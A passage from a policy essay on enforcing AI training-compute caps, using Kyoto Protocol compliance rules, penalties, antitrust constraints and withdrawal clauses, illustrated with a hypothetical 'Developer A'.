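The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, offers a model for the later stages. It limited industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions over a fixed window from 2008 to 2012. Expert teams reviewed each country's figures and could recommend "conservative adjustments" to poor-quality estimates, according to the GHG Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge*. The country could accept the adjustment or take the matter to a compliance committee. A compute recount could likewise use a cautious estimate in place of any figure that Developer A could not support.

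Under the United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the committee's enforcement branch then had three weeks to screen out complaints that were trivial or lacked evidence. The accused country could see all the information used against it, reply in writing, ask for a hearing and present experts. After that, the branch issued a preliminary finding, considered another reply and made its final decision.

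Kyoto's procedure took 35 weeks if everyone used the full time allowed. On that schedule, a case about Developer A's fifth quarter would end in the eighth quarter, after the rolling total had fallen back to 142 million. Kyoto also had a faster procedure, of about 14 weeks, for disputes over which countries could trade emission allowances. Eight weeks would be tight, but compute disputes involve fewer records than disputes over a country's emissions.

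If the verifier takes six weeks to check its records before the query, even an eight-week procedure would end after the sixth quarter. Until the ruling, Developer A should have to plan around the verifier's figure. It would then know early in the sixth quarter that it could use only 27 million chip-hours.

Screening out trivial cases saves work, but developers can treat a known cutoff as the real limit. If the verifier ignored any excess under 1 percent, Developer A could aim for 161.5 million every time. The agreement should therefore require Developer A to offset even a small excess, but without a hearing.

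Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a host country would have to give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A developer could move a job elsewhere in that time but would struggle to move thousands of chips unnoticed. The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, another number chosen for political reasons. An executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the US and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, which an agreement that depends on surprise inspections shouldn't allow.

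The ruling also needs some protection from vetoes. Kyoto's enforcement branch had ten members, who sat as individuals. If they couldn't reach consensus, they needed a three-fourths majority that included most of the voting members from industrialized countries and most of those from other countries. A country that had exceeded its emissions limit could appeal only if it believed the process had been unfair, and the decision stood during the appeal. A panel for Developer A could be much smaller, but it should also be able to rule without the consent of the party it is judging, as the River Master can on the Pecos.

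### Repaying the excess

Under the United Nations procedures, a country that exceeded its emissions limit lost 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. By the same rule, Developer A would lose 3.9 million chip-hours from its next allowance for an excess of 3 million. The extra 30 percent works like interest, at about 5.4 percent a year if five years pass between the excess and the deduction.

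Subtracting an overrun from the developer's limit restores the quantity that the agreement was meant to protect, and the verifier needs no new measurements to enforce it. But it doesn't burden a developer that wouldn't have used those hours anyway. Subtracting 3.9 million from Developer A's limit would leave 156.1 million. The company used only 142 and 146 million in the windows ending in the seventh and eighth quarters, so it could make up the full overrun without canceling any jobs.

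A developer could also keep postponing the repayment. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, notes this objection to Kyoto's rule. Suppose Developer A exceeded each reduced limit by the amount it was supposed to repay. Its debt would grow by 30 percent each time, so an excess of 3 million chip-hours would become a debt of about 41 million after ten rounds. The agreement should therefore set a repayment deadline of perhaps four quarters, with a harsher remedy for missing it.

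If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the 3.9 million chip-hours that Developer A gives up a year after the overrun could have done work that would have taken 11.7 million chip-hours at the time of the overrun. Developer A then gives up more computing work than it gained, but it may still benefit overall if having the hours early let it release a model before its competitors.

Kyoto's members together emitted less than their combined limit, but this doesn't show that the 1.3 rule works. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, by the French climate research institute I4CE, attributes an estimated 2.2 billion tonnes a year of the surplus to "hot air", allowances that former Soviet bloc countries didn't need because their economies had collapsed before the limits began. The US never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew in 2012. I4CE estimates that their participation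 would have reduced the surplus by about 1 billion tonnes a year, and that neither this nor the absence of hot air would alone have pushed the group over its limit.

Countries over their limits could also avoid the penalty by buying unused allowances from others in the 100 days after the final review. If a compute-use agreement covered several developers, Developer A could similarly buy 3 million chip-hours from one that had trained less. That would keep the group's total within the limit, but it wouldn't undo whatever Developer A had gained from its burst.

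Kyoto's penalty was also legally weak, because the treaty required an amendment before any penalty could be binding, and the 2005 text postponed that amendment. A compute-use agreement should contain its remedies from the start, because a party that has just exceeded its limit has little reason to approve them.

### Fines, suspension and withdrawal

The parties could base a fine on the rental price of the extra chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, Developer A's 3 million extra hours would cost $9 million to rent. A fine of that size would matter little to a company whose 60,000 chips cost almost $1.6 billion a year at the same price. The fine also has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If the verifier detects one overrun in three, a developer that cares only about money will comply only if the fine is more than three times its expected gain from the overrun. Christoph proposes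 random audits and penalties that increase with repeated violations, to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

Suspending some of a developer's compute affects its training directly, and nobody has to put a price on the violation. The agreement could lower Developer A's quarterly ceiling from 60 million chip-hours to 40 million until it had offset its overrun, which would prevent another burst without interrupting service to customers. If the problem is missing records, the verifier could follow Scher and colleagues and have the operator turn off the chips involved. Developer A's 8 million unaccounted chip-hours equal about 3,650 chips running for a quarter. Turning off a whole data center would be hard to justify unless the company had refused access to it.

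The last resort is for the other parties to stop complying or withdraw. This threat is credible only for serious violations, because carrying it out over an overrun of 3 million chip-hours would mean losing the whole agreement. It may still be the main sanction between states. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that no country can shut down another's chips and concludes that major powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

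A sensible order would be automatic repayment for a small overrun, a lower ceiling and a fine if it happens again, and a shutdown of the chips involved if the developer refuses an inspection. Withdrawal would be for something like a secret data center. The IPCC report cites research arguing that penalties should be more than proportionate to the violation, but also notes a warning against adding adversarial measures such as sanctions. Both concerns are reasonable. Companies are more likely to report honest overruns if the penalties for them are light and the penalties for concealment are heavy.

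### When companies can't simply agree

If companies made such an agreement among themselves, US antitrust law could be a bigger obstacle than the meters. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts judge some agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Courts treat others, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever their benefits.

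A court might see a limit on AI training as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as per se illegal. It distinguishes joint investment in safety research, where each company still decides its own schedule, from a promise to slow down together. The firm lists limits on training compute among the forms of coordination that raise antitrust questions, and says existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of the problem.

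On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and that customers would get less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements contain no measured limit, so a written agreement with quarterly figures and fines would give a plaintiff much more evidence.

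Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. As its title suggests, the Trump administration suspected them of trying to protect themselves from competition. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had sounded more flexible, telling Semafor that he was open to "creative solutions" but would still pursue unlawful collaboration (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

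A cap on each company's training is closer to what antitrust law forbids than shared testing or research is. Some lawyers think companies already have more freedom than this debate implies. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. They may be right about testing and research, but enforcement makes a private cap riskier still, because competitors who check one another's output and punish anyone who exceeds a quota are doing what a cartel does. Developer A could refuse to pay a fine and argue in court that the agreement was illegal and therefore unenforceable. A limit set by law, with a public verifier, would avoid most of these problems.

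Laws against false statements can support a compute limit but can't replace one. If Developer A truthfully reported 163 million chip-hours, it would have broken the limit without lying. If it knew the total was 163 million and reported 158 million, it could be liable for the false report even if no law limited its training. Dean and Larsen's proposal to publish compute figures in legally binding disclosures relies on this liability. The size of the penalty also matters. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, the price of about 333,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour. Investors who relied on a false figure in a listed company's financial disclosures might be able to claim far more.

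Voluntary pledges are even weaker. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. According to The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, the accord is under 400 words long and doesn't make companies liable for breaking it. One lawyer quoted in the article thinks such codes still carry some weight, particularly while demands for regulation are growing.

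Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord mostly states what the signers "believe" each company "should" do. Nobody can prove that a company has violated a belief. The article's author negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the US for security risks, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. "Developer A shall use no more than 160 million chip-hours" meets the requirement to be verifiable, because a meter reading can show that the developer exceeded the limit.

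Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that the accord's signers had since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. The controls Reuters lists concern how models behave and which systems they access. None of them limits compute, so the auditors would have no compute total to check.

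### How the limits end

Developers and states will want to know when they can train freely again. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their rules on ending mostly covered members that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends that a compute limit last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it.

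Conditions for ending the limit are hard to write because the ones that are easy to check are poor measures of the danger. Anyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then, and developers that expect the limit to end can prepare to expand as soon as it does. Progress in safety research would be a more relevant condition, but experts disagree about how much is enough. Finke also considers waiting until AI causes few incidents. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. However, having few incidents under the limit wouldn't show that training without it was safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

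Under Finke's plan, a party that wants to train freely may just need to refuse every proposed condition until the five years are over. Keeping the last limits in force would prevent this, but some states might then refuse to sign, because another party's veto could bind them indefinitely. A compromise is to make the two-year extension automatic and end the agreement after it unless the parties renew.

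States will also want a way to leave early. Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement starting to build a very large data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far also took about four months. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice.

For an agreement with a four-quarter window, 12 months' notice of withdrawal is better. Suppose Developer A used 40, 40, 20 and 60 million chip-hours in four quarters, and its government then gave notice. With four months' notice, Developer A could use another 40 million in the next quarter, for a total of 100 million in six months, and its government could leave soon afterward. With 12 months' notice, Developer A could use only 100 million in the three quarters after the 60 million, so it would still have to offset the burst. If the parties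 need a faster exit in an emergency, they could at least keep the meters running during the notice period and require the departing party to settle any debt before it leaves.

Withdrawal clauses haven't always led to a clear exit. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but many members don't recognize its withdrawal. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Russia accused the US of violating New START, a treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, and suspended its own participation before the treaty expired. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

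Finke prefers to raise a compute limit in steps. Developer A's limit might rise from 160 million chip-hours to 200 million, and then to 250 million a year later if the parties found the conditions still held. Gradual increases would reduce the risk that developers move all their compute into training on the day an agreement ends. The quarterly ceiling should rise more slowly than the annual limit, because a mistake about safety would do more damage during a sudden burst of compute use.
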